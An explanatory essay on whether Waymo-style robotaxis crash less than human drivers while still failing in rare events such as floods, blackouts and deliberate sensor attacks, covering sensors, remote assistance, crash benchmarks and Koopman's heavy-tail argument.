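# Whether autonomous driving can be safer than human drivers and still fail in rare disasters and attacks

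## What the claim says and how a driverless car perceives the road

A driverless car travels with nobody at the wheel. Its sensors, software and computers form its driving system. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Over the same years, driverless cars have stalled in blackouts and driven into floodwater, and researchers have fooled their sensors.

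The view that driving systems can be safer than people and still fail in disasters and attacks combines three claims: they crash less than people in ordinary conditions, they do worse than people in rare events such as a flood or a citywide power cut, and someone who sets out to deceive them can do so. The first claim has solid independent support. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers.

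All three can be true together, because a crash rate is an average over every mile and rare conditions fill few miles. As an invented example, suppose people crash at a rate of 1 in ordinary driving and the driving system at 0.32, and one mile in 10,000 falls in a disaster. Over the other 9,999 miles, the system's total is lower by 0.68 × 9,999, or about 6,800. For the two averages to be equal, its crash rate on the disaster mile would have to exceed a person's by about 6,800 times the ordinary human rate. With these numbers, in a flood the system could crash at hundreds of times a person's rate and still have the lower average overall.

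But that sum gives a crash that drowns a passenger the same weight as one that dents a door. It also hides shared failures, in which one cause makes many cars in a fleet fail at the same time. The dispute is therefore largely about how often rare events happen, how bad they are and how many cars they affect at once. The rest of the dispute is about what anyone has shown, since miles driven on ordinary streets include few floods and may include no attacks.

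### From sensor to steering

Suppose a robotaxi is about to turn left at a green light on a wet evening. A car is coming the other way, and a pedestrian stands at the far kerb.

Only a driverless car's cameras can detect that a traffic light is green. They record the colour and texture needed to recognise signs, signals and lane markings. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes in its comparison of sensors that cameras are poor at measuring distance and speed. They also work less well in darkness and bad weather.

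Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of near-infrared laser light and timing the echoes. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) gives the distance as d = c × Δt / 2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between sending a pulse and detecting its return. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away, the echo takes about 0.2 millionths of a second. Hundreds of thousands of echoes a second build up a three-dimensional "point cloud" of the scene, by day or night. However, lidar does not register colour, and *AD$^2$* (2026) lists dark and mirror-like objects among those that lidar detects badly.

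Radar does the same with radio waves, and it is the best of the three at measuring the speed of the oncoming car. Rain and fog barely affect it. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, pedestrians reflect them weakly, and wood lets nearly all of them through. Radar's picture is coarse, and it is less sensitive to stationary objects. Waymo (2026) reports that its sixth-generation sensors also include microphones, which can pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view.

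A driverless car carries several kinds of sensor so that each can make up for another's weaknesses. A pedestrian who is faint on radar and dim on camera should still stand out in the lidar data. But in some weather the sensors provide less backup than their number suggests. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates both cameras and lidar as poor in fog, which leaves the car relying mostly on radar, the sensor that captures the least detail.

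Combining the sensors' readings is called sensor fusion, and engineers can do it at different stages. They can merge the raw data before any analysis, for instance by projecting radar points onto the camera image. They can run each sensor's data through its own network and merge the extracted features, which Wei and colleagues describe as the most common method. Or they can produce a separate list of objects from each sensor and reconcile the lists at the end. When one sensor is wrong, this choice determines at what stage the error can be checked against the other sensors' data and how easily an engineer can find it afterwards.

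After fusion, the car detects objects and lists the type, position and speed of each, along with the signals and the free road. These steps together are called perception. The car also locates itself on a stored map, a detailed survey of lanes, kerbs and signals made in advance. Waymo treats the map as a "prior", an expectation that live sensor readings can correct. The map supplies the lane lines that glare has hidden at the wet junction, but it gives the car a wrong expectation where the road has changed since the survey.

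Prediction software then estimates where everyone will be over the next few seconds, including whether the pedestrian will step out. Planning software picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and the controls turn it into steering and braking. An early mistake can grow as it passes through these stages. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, points out that prediction turns a small error in position into a larger one in the future, so a false object some distance away can make the car forecast a collision and brake hard. A mistake can also disappear if data from other sensors outweigh it during fusion or if it lasts for only one camera frame.

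Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines sensor data and a slower vision-language model, trained on both images and text, for scenes that need interpretation. In the company's example, a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane, and the slower model can prompt a detour. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Some competitors instead use a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this approach adds risk because even the best models "still hallucinate". He has a commercial interest in Waymo's approach, and neither source reports how often the validation layer catches bad plans.

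### When the car cannot continue

When the car still can't interpret a scene, it can request remote assistance, in which staff in an operations centre answer its questions without steering it directly. SAE International's standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), gives the example of a car that stops for an object that looks too big to drive over. An assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 such agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, a ratio that works only if requests are spread through the day.

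The line between advising and driving is less clear in practice than in the definition. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only a US-based event response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's software can reject advice, but it does not always reject bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. All seven companies the office questioned declined to disclose how often their staff step in. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant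 should be judged together. That seems right, and it means the crash record already includes the assistants' work on days when they were available.

If no answer comes, or a part breaks, the car makes a fallback stop, pulling over or halting because its system has determined that it cannot continue safely. SAE International calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The standard allows the car to stop on the shoulder or in its current lane.

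### Operating domain and levels

A robotaxi is designed to drive only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions its makers intend it to handle. SAE International sorts driving features into levels by which parts of the driving the human and the system each do, and under what conditions.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Limited domain? |
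|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives | – |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Everything else, and supervises | Yes |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Watches the road, and supervises | Yes |
| 3 | All the driving | Takes over when alerted | Yes |
| 4 | All the driving, and the fallback stop | Nothing | Yes |
| 5 | All the driving, and the fallback stop | Nothing | No |

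Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4, and IIHS notes that Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist. A vehicle can reach a high level without much driving skill. Airport shuttles on fenced tracks reached Level 4 decades ago because so little can happen to them. Even a Level 5 car might have to stop and wait in some conditions, and the standard lists flooded roads and white-out snowstorms among them. In a flood, any driving system therefore needs to recognise the water in time and stop somewhere sensible.

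A Level 2 system, the kind that carmakers sell to the public, differs from a robotaxi even when much of the software is alike, because a human driver must notice what the system misses. Its crash rate therefore reflects the system and the driver together, and a hazard the system missed may not appear in the crash data because the driver braked. Supervising is also monotonous, and IIHS observes that attention fades and many drivers trust the technology too much. Crash figures for supervised cars can't show whether a robotaxi would do better or worse alone. For the same reason, the driver may still notice a hazard when an attack fools a Level 2 car's software.

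### Rare events and chosen ones

Much of a driving system consists of learned models. Engineers give a network many labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This training does little to determine the network's output for an input unlike any of the examples, but the network still produces one, sometimes with high confidence. An out-of-distribution event is a situation unlike those on which the system was trained and tested.

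A dip in the road filled with brown water is hard for a driverless car to perceive. The smooth surface reflects much of the lidar's light away from the sensor. *FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) reports that lidar often gives no reliable points across most of the water. Its data come from an instrumented Renault Zoe driven as close as was safe to flood sites around Brisbane. The cameras record an image, but water varies a great deal in appearance, and a network that has learned to treat a flat, unobstructed surface as free road may do so here. The stored map shows a lane, and none of these inputs gives the water's depth.

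Public training data on water hazards is also scarce. Malone and colleagues list the widely used public driving datasets, including Waymo's own, and find water hazards missing from them. One of the main water-hazard datasets, with 985 labelled images of puddles, became unavailable when its storage service shut down. Companies' private driving logs may hold far more examples, so the shortage in public data is only weak evidence of what Waymo's models have been trained on.

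A driverless car can detect a hazard and still respond to it badly. In May 2026 Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes a car that detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and went on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a second recall that summer, for cars driving at speed into freeway construction zones. It gives causes in both perception and response: failing to recognise the zone, and giving priority to avoiding other hazards.

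In a perception attack, somebody deliberately changes a scene or a sensor's input so that the driving system registers something false or misses something real. The attacker picks the change because the system fails on it, whereas a flood occurs regardless of how well the system handles it. Let P(x) be how often situation x occurs on the road and f(x) the chance that the system fails in it. Everyday mileage estimates the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all situations, so a situation that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the sum, even if f(x) is close to 1. An attacker searches for an x where f(x) is large and then brings it about, so the old P(x) no longer indicates how often x will occur. If engineers repair the fault, the attacker can look for another.

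Attacks are not necessarily easy. An attacker can use only changes that are physically within reach at the right place and time, and Zhang and colleagues stress that fooling one component does not guarantee that the car as a whole will cause harm.

### Crashing, stopping and obstructing

"Failure" here means any of three outcomes. A driving system can cause a crash. It can stop where its passengers are in danger, such as in a fast lane or rising water. It can also obstruct other people while its passengers are unharmed, for instance by blocking a fire engine. Evidence about one kind of failure is of little use for judging the others.

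Crash statistics count collisions, so they can miss other kinds of harm. The IIHS researchers removed incidents that involved no real crash, which was correct for their purpose but would exclude a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance without touching it, and might exclude a car halted in floodwater. The definition of a minimal risk condition has a similar gap because the only risk it mentions is that of a crash. A car stopped in its lane can satisfy the wording while its passengers are stranded or a rescue crew waits behind it. Reducing one kind of harm can also increase another. For example, software that stops sooner at standing water should enter fewer floods but block more lanes.

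## The view that the everyday crash record should decide

People who would base their trust in robotaxis on everyday crash rates start with the ordinary ways drivers hurt people. In 2023, crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers killed 12,429 people in the United States, close to a third of all traffic deaths. The figure comes from *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, an essay by NetChoice, a technology trade association that opposes limits on robotaxis. Thousands more died because a driver was distracted or too tired to react. A driving system doesn't drink, doze off or look at a phone. If replacing drivers prevents crashes, a city that keeps robotaxis out until someone proves how they behave in floods will have those crashes while it waits.

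Waymo supports the point about waiting with a model from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. RAND compared two policies, releasing driving systems once they are slightly safer than people and holding them back for years until they are much safer, and found that early release could prevent more harm. However, the model takes a crash rate as its input, so its result is reliable only to the extent that the rate accounts for rare failures. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, published by the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains of a double standard in which people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

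The everyday crash record also includes unusual situations. Waymo argues that its cars regularly meet pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles and drivers running red lights, and that its crash rates could not be so low if the cars handled these badly. The company puts a lifetime of driving at about 850,000 miles, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's 271.3 million miles therefore equal about 320 lifetimes. An event that a typical driver meets once in a lifetime should have happened to the fleet about 320 times. An event that only one driver in a thousand ever meets should have happened 0.3 times, so it probably hasn't happened yet. Waymo's argument is therefore good for once-in-a-lifetime events but gives almost no support for the much rarer ones.

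Waymo only partly holds this view. It says crash comparisons are not meant to establish whether a system is "safe enough". To establish that, it prepares a safety case before releasing the software, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system presents no unreasonable risk. NetChoice goes further than Waymo and treats whether autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers as the question that matters.

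### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo's latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles driven with no human at the wheel. Its cars drove 92.1 million of them in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers adjusted to match the places and roads where its cars drove.

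| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% (55 fewer) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% (841 fewer) |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% (357 fewer) |
| Airbag opens in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The serious-injury result in the top row is based on very few crashes. A 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between roughly 85% and 99% if the benchmark is exact. The injury row implies about 183 crashes against 1,024 expected, and the same method gives a narrower range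 of about 79% to 85%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for either result. However, the intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark. The Poisson model also requires crashes to be independent, which they would not be if a shared failure caused several of them. The serious-injury row includes deaths, but Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths on their own.

Waymo's safety record doesn't seem to have worsened recently, although the figures pool all its driverless miles since 2020 and could hide a decline in safety. In the previous release, Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles, also an 82% reduction. Subtracting that release from the current one leaves roughly 28 injury crashes between April and June 2026, where the benchmark predicts about 160. This estimate is rough because Waymo rounds its published percentages and sometimes revises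 its data. But the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also reports a falling crash rate per million miles, based on an analysis of federal data.

Waymo's breakdown by crash type is more informative than its totals. For crashes with any reported injury, it gives these counts:

| Crash type | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
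| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

This is roughly the pattern to expect from removing human lapses. Drivers who run off the road with no other vehicle involved, or who misjudge a gap at a junction, have usually made a mistake, and those crashes have nearly vanished. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen much less and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A robotaxi that drives correctly can still be hit from behind. Among crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag, Waymo found no statistically significant reduction in head-on crashes (9 against 13 expected) or secondary crashes (19 against 30 expected).

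Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern without mileage data. Jang compared the mix of crash types in 828 incidents that American operators reported for 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also scarce among driverless cars' crashes, but that finding is less certain because it depends on how a language model classified the operators' written accounts.

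Jang's result for rear-end crashes is the clearest. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended them. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, since each such crash has one vehicle in each role. The mix of crash types shows that Waymo's mileage figures did not create this pattern, though it can't show whether a fleet crashes less often overall.

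In its publicity, Waymo turns the 841 avoided crashes into "at least 841 people" who avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person per crash. The 841 is an estimate, calculated by subtracting Waymo's crash count from a constructed benchmark.

### How the human benchmark is built

The benchmark for human drivers uses police crash records from the states where Waymo operates and estimates of how far people drive there. Kristofer Kusano, a researcher at Waymo, explains in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) that the data are filtered by vehicle type, road type and geography. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways and covers only the counties where Waymo drives.

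Waymo then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and has one crash with somebody outside the fleet has the same record as either driver, but its crash rate would seem twice as high if compared with one crash per 200 miles. For the whole United States in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

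The next step is to weight the human crash rate by where the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving in the centre, a fair benchmark for them is 4.8. Waymo does this weighting with small map cells and publishes the mileage for each. The weighting is one reason its injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

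Waymo can't weight by hour in the same way, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash if they drove the same hours.

Finally, Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles and the 841 avoided crashes would become about 510, but Waymo's advantage would shrink only from 82% to about 74%. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit every city. It doesn't apply the correction to the serious-injury and airbag figures.

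The comparison leaves out some events. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle, because police records leave out vehicles that nobody hit. If two other cars collide while swerving around a robotaxi that has stopped in a traffic lane, the crash doesn't count. The benchmark also excludes freeways, although Waymo began driving passengers on them in 2025. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since barred the company from the state's freeways, after incidents that included three robotaxis entering a closed construction zone on Route 101. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have counted even if the benchmark had included freeways.

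### The insurance institute's count

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), instead removed minor incidents from the robotaxi total. The researchers read the operators' accounts of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of the three had to agree.

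Researchers have to sort Waymo's incidents before comparing them with human crashes reported to police. In the sample Teoh and colleagues used, Waymo's cars had 372 incidents on public roads over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is a raw rate of 7.4 per million miles, against a human police-reported rate of 4.06. But federal rules at the time required operators to report contacts that hardly any motorist would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues judged that 25 of the 372 were police-reportable and another 39 might have been. They counted all 64, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo than counting only the 25.

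The resulting rate is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower (68% to 89%), and Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The study found no advantage for cyclists. Waymo's rate for cyclist crashes was 19% above the human rate, but it was based on only three crashes, and the interval is so wide that the true rate could be far lower or several times higher.

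The 68% is smaller than Waymo's 82% largely because it covers every crash worth reporting, including those with only dented metal, many of which happen when another driver hits a robotaxi. It also includes the "maybe" cases and isn't adjusted for crashes that people fail to report. For injury crashes alone, the two studies' figures are nearly the same, at 81% and 82%, even though the studies adjusted opposite sides of the comparison. This agreement is the best reason to believe that neither adjustment created the result.

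The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate there only 35% below the human one. Their human benchmark covered the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars then drove mostly in the dense city itself. Their human injury rate is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in that fivefold gap, and location probably explains most of the rest. The 35% is therefore likely to be too low, but Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco injury crashes also depends heavily on its weighting. Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 would still be about half the human rate if that rate were 1.27.

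IIHS reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The rate is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had, so the early result has little weight now.

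The study's main weakness is that it relies on the researchers' judgement of accounts that the operators wrote. The federal forms provide a check because they record whether police were involved. Police were involved in 16% of the incidents that the researchers judged unreportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the reportable ones. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police had some part in about 83 of the 372 incidents. Using 83 instead of 64 would still put Waymo's rate about 60% below the human one. Seven of the 64 crashes also had injuries of unknown severity or no confirmed injuries, and treating all seven as injury crashes would still leave an advantage of about 72%, down from 81%.

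### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, and it might misstate either for commercial reasons. The law requires the crash reports, and NHTSA can act against operators that file incomplete ones. It did so against Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that failed to report fully on a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but to show a 68% reduction where none existed, it would have to claim more than three times the miles it had driven. A false claim that large would be hard to reconcile with the size of its fleet and the number of its rides.

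Smaller distortions are more plausible. Jang's software, which classified the written accounts, identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Jang attributes this to how operators frame the text. IIHS's researchers may have read more critically than the software, but they too depended on what the operators chose to describe. The serious-injury figure is also uncertain, because Waymo marks a case "unknown" when it can't obtain the police report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

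Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that crashing less than people do "does not mean" a driverless fleet is safe. Waymo uses a stricter standard in its own testing, a simulated driver who is sober and watching the danger. But nobody knows how many miles real drivers cover in that state, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

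If eliminating drunk driving removed a third of human injury crashes, Waymo's injury rate would still be roughly 73% below the remaining human rate. That assumption is generous, because a third is about alcohol's share of deaths. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need to crash at less than a fifth of the average rate, which some may do. The right comparison depends on the decision. For a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, the average driver is a sensible comparison, since robotaxis will replace trips by all sorts of people. A careful driver deciding whether to take one has less reason to use that comparison.

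Critics quoted by Infobae also say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ageing fleet of human-driven cars mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But Waymo estimates that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and that these make up about a quarter of all crashes. On those estimates, fitting it to every car would prevent about one crash in eight, far less than 82%.

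Insurance data provide a more direct test. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. NBC Bay Area's *Waymo's robotaxis surpass 25 million miles, but are they safer than humans?* reports nine property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, and two injury claims where they would have had 26, reductions of 88% and 92%. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison was with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. NetChoice calls these the safest human-driven cars on the road, which is too strong because the group is defined by age alone. The 90% figure is imprecise because it rests on only two injury claims, and Waymo helped to produce it.

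A better objection is that a robotaxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes involved empty vehicles. Among the more severe crashes in Jang's sample, somebody was injured in 44% of those involving an occupied driverless car, 14% of those involving an empty one, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity to empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags open even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82%. This convincingly supports the claim that its cars crash less. The airbag rows are a better guide than the injury row for a passenger who wants to know the risk of being hurt.

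Robotaxis could also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% before crashes rose overall, but this calculation is wrong. At 18% of the human injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose. Any miles that replace no human driving, such as those on trips people would otherwise have made by train, add some crashes.

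According to Infobae, Koopman argues that company dashboards of pooled results can serve as public relations that plays down unusual failures. Better benchmarks can't answer this objection, because even a perfectly accurate average could be used in the same way.

### Other operators

Almost all of this evidence concerns Waymo. American operators must report crashes, but no national rule makes them report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. NetChoice concludes from the Swiss Re and IIHS studies that autonomous driving is "consistently safer than human driving", though both studies calculated rates only for Waymo.

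Cruise's record is a reason not to generalise from Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's incidents to be police-reportable or possibly so, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's reportable driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Cruise drove mainly in San Francisco, which may explain some of the difference, and the numbers are small. Cruise's crash rate is unknown. The company stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

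Amazon's Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS sample, counting supervised testing and the "maybe" cases. Without knowing its mileage, we can't tell whether that is a very good record or a bad one. In Jang's rear-end comparison, driverless cars from companies other than Waymo struck another vehicle about 14 times for every 100 times they were struck, with an interval from 0 to 45. That is encouraging about one type of crash, but most of those companies' driverless incidents in the sample probably came from Cruise.

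Tesla and Zoox both claim that their technology is safer than human drivers. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* notes that neither company shares the mileage that IIHS would have needed to include it. According to the Los Angeles Times, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the vehicle launched in Austin. The investigation is not a finding of fault. After one day there was no driving record to draw on, and Tesla's figures for supervised cars can't substitute for one.

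These studies provide no evidence on whether the Chinese operators, including Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, are safer than human drivers. The federal files cover only American roads, and a benchmark made from Californian police records would not suit Wuhan or Beijing. A fair comparison would need each operator's crashes and driverless mileage, and local records of how often human drivers crash on the same streets.

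## The view that rare failures need proof of their own

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that robotaxis should crash no more often than people do, but he thinks they should have to meet other conditions as well. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a country where every car drives itself and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but hardly anyone would accept it even though it would save 30,000 lives a year, so people must care about more than the total number of deaths.

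Koopman calls a group of failures with a common feature a "risk hot spot". His examples include driving into floodwater, entering closed construction zones and blocking emergency vehicles. He treats avoiding each one as a separate requirement, so a low average crash rate can't make up for failing to meet it.

Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, focuses on foreseeable emergencies. After Waymo's cars stalled in a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "California loses power all the time." The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*) wants developers and local officials to plan together for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by robotaxis. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and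 Widen, 2024) criticises industry standards for concentrating on hazards engineers have already identified and for assuming that a person supervises the car.

Those who hold this view all want evidence about conditions that rarely occur in a fleet's mileage. Koopman told Cyprus Mail that when an operator mishandles a blackout, regulators should require "some sort of proof" that it can handle an earthquake.

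### Many kinds of surprise, each of them rare

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything that appears too rarely in a system's training data. An edge case can look ordinary. A car should stop for a pedestrian resting a hand on the post of an ordinary stop sign, let them cross and drive on. If the person is instead holding a loose pole with the same sign on top, they are directing traffic around roadworks, and the car should wait until they turn the sign to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on the combination.

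Thirty features of a scene, each either present or absent, can combine in more than a billion ways. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on rare problems in general, concludes that fixing one won't fix the others because each is different in kind. People who build driving systems describe the same difficulty. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball.

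Koopman says that such surprises have a "heavy tail", meaning that each poses a negligible risk alone but there are so many that their combined risk is not negligible. Koopman (2018) gives the example of a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and whose engineers test it for a billion miles and repair every fault they find.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
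|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during the test | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises, before repairs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises, after repairs | Far more, if every repair works | 1.01 million |

The car is equally dangerous at the start in both cases. If a kind of surprise occurs at a rate of p per mile, the chance that it stays unseen for N miles is e^(−pN). Once engineers have fixed every kind they have seen, the remaining rate is the sum of p × e^(−pN) over all kinds. With 100,000 kinds, halving that rate would take about 69 billion miles, or 255 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. This is why Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make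 a car acceptably safe.

Koopman chose these numbers for illustration, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. An estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good could help show which case is closer to reality. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is approximately the share of recorded surprises whose kind has occurred only once. That share would be close to zero with Koopman's 100 kinds and about 99% with his 100,000. An operator could calculate the share from its own incident logs, although the result would depend on how finely it sorted the incidents into kinds.

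### What would make the argument fail

The arithmetic assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds belong to 100 families of 1,000, and that repairing any member repairs its whole family. Each family then turns up once per 100 million miles on average, so the car should encounter all of them in the billion-mile test. A car that has learned to avoid any solid object, even one it can't identify, doesn't need separate training to avoid disco balls. If driving systems generalise this well, the heavy-tail argument is much weaker. Koopman thinks engineers are unlikely to solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future, but this is an expert's judgement unsupported by measurement.

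A car could also stay safe in situations it can't interpret, provided it detects that they are unfamiliar. If it detected 99 out of 100 such situations and stopped safely each time, the danger from them would fall a hundredfold, even if nobody had listed them in advance. But learned models are often overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and stopping can itself be dangerous. Koopman argues that companies have already given up on training for every edge case and now rely on remote assistants to supply common sense. For that to work, the car has to request help in time, and the assistant has to understand the scene, be able to resolve it and give the right advice.

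The heavy-tail argument is also a weaker objection to the crash record than it first appears. Mileage measures the combined rate of all surprises, even if nobody knows what kinds exist. If Waymo's cars had met an unsafe surprise every million miles, they would have met about 271 over their 271.3 million miles, whether there were 100 kinds or 100,000. They had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death over that distance. Koopman's example shows that engineers may struggle to lower the rate further, but it isn't evidence that the rate is high.

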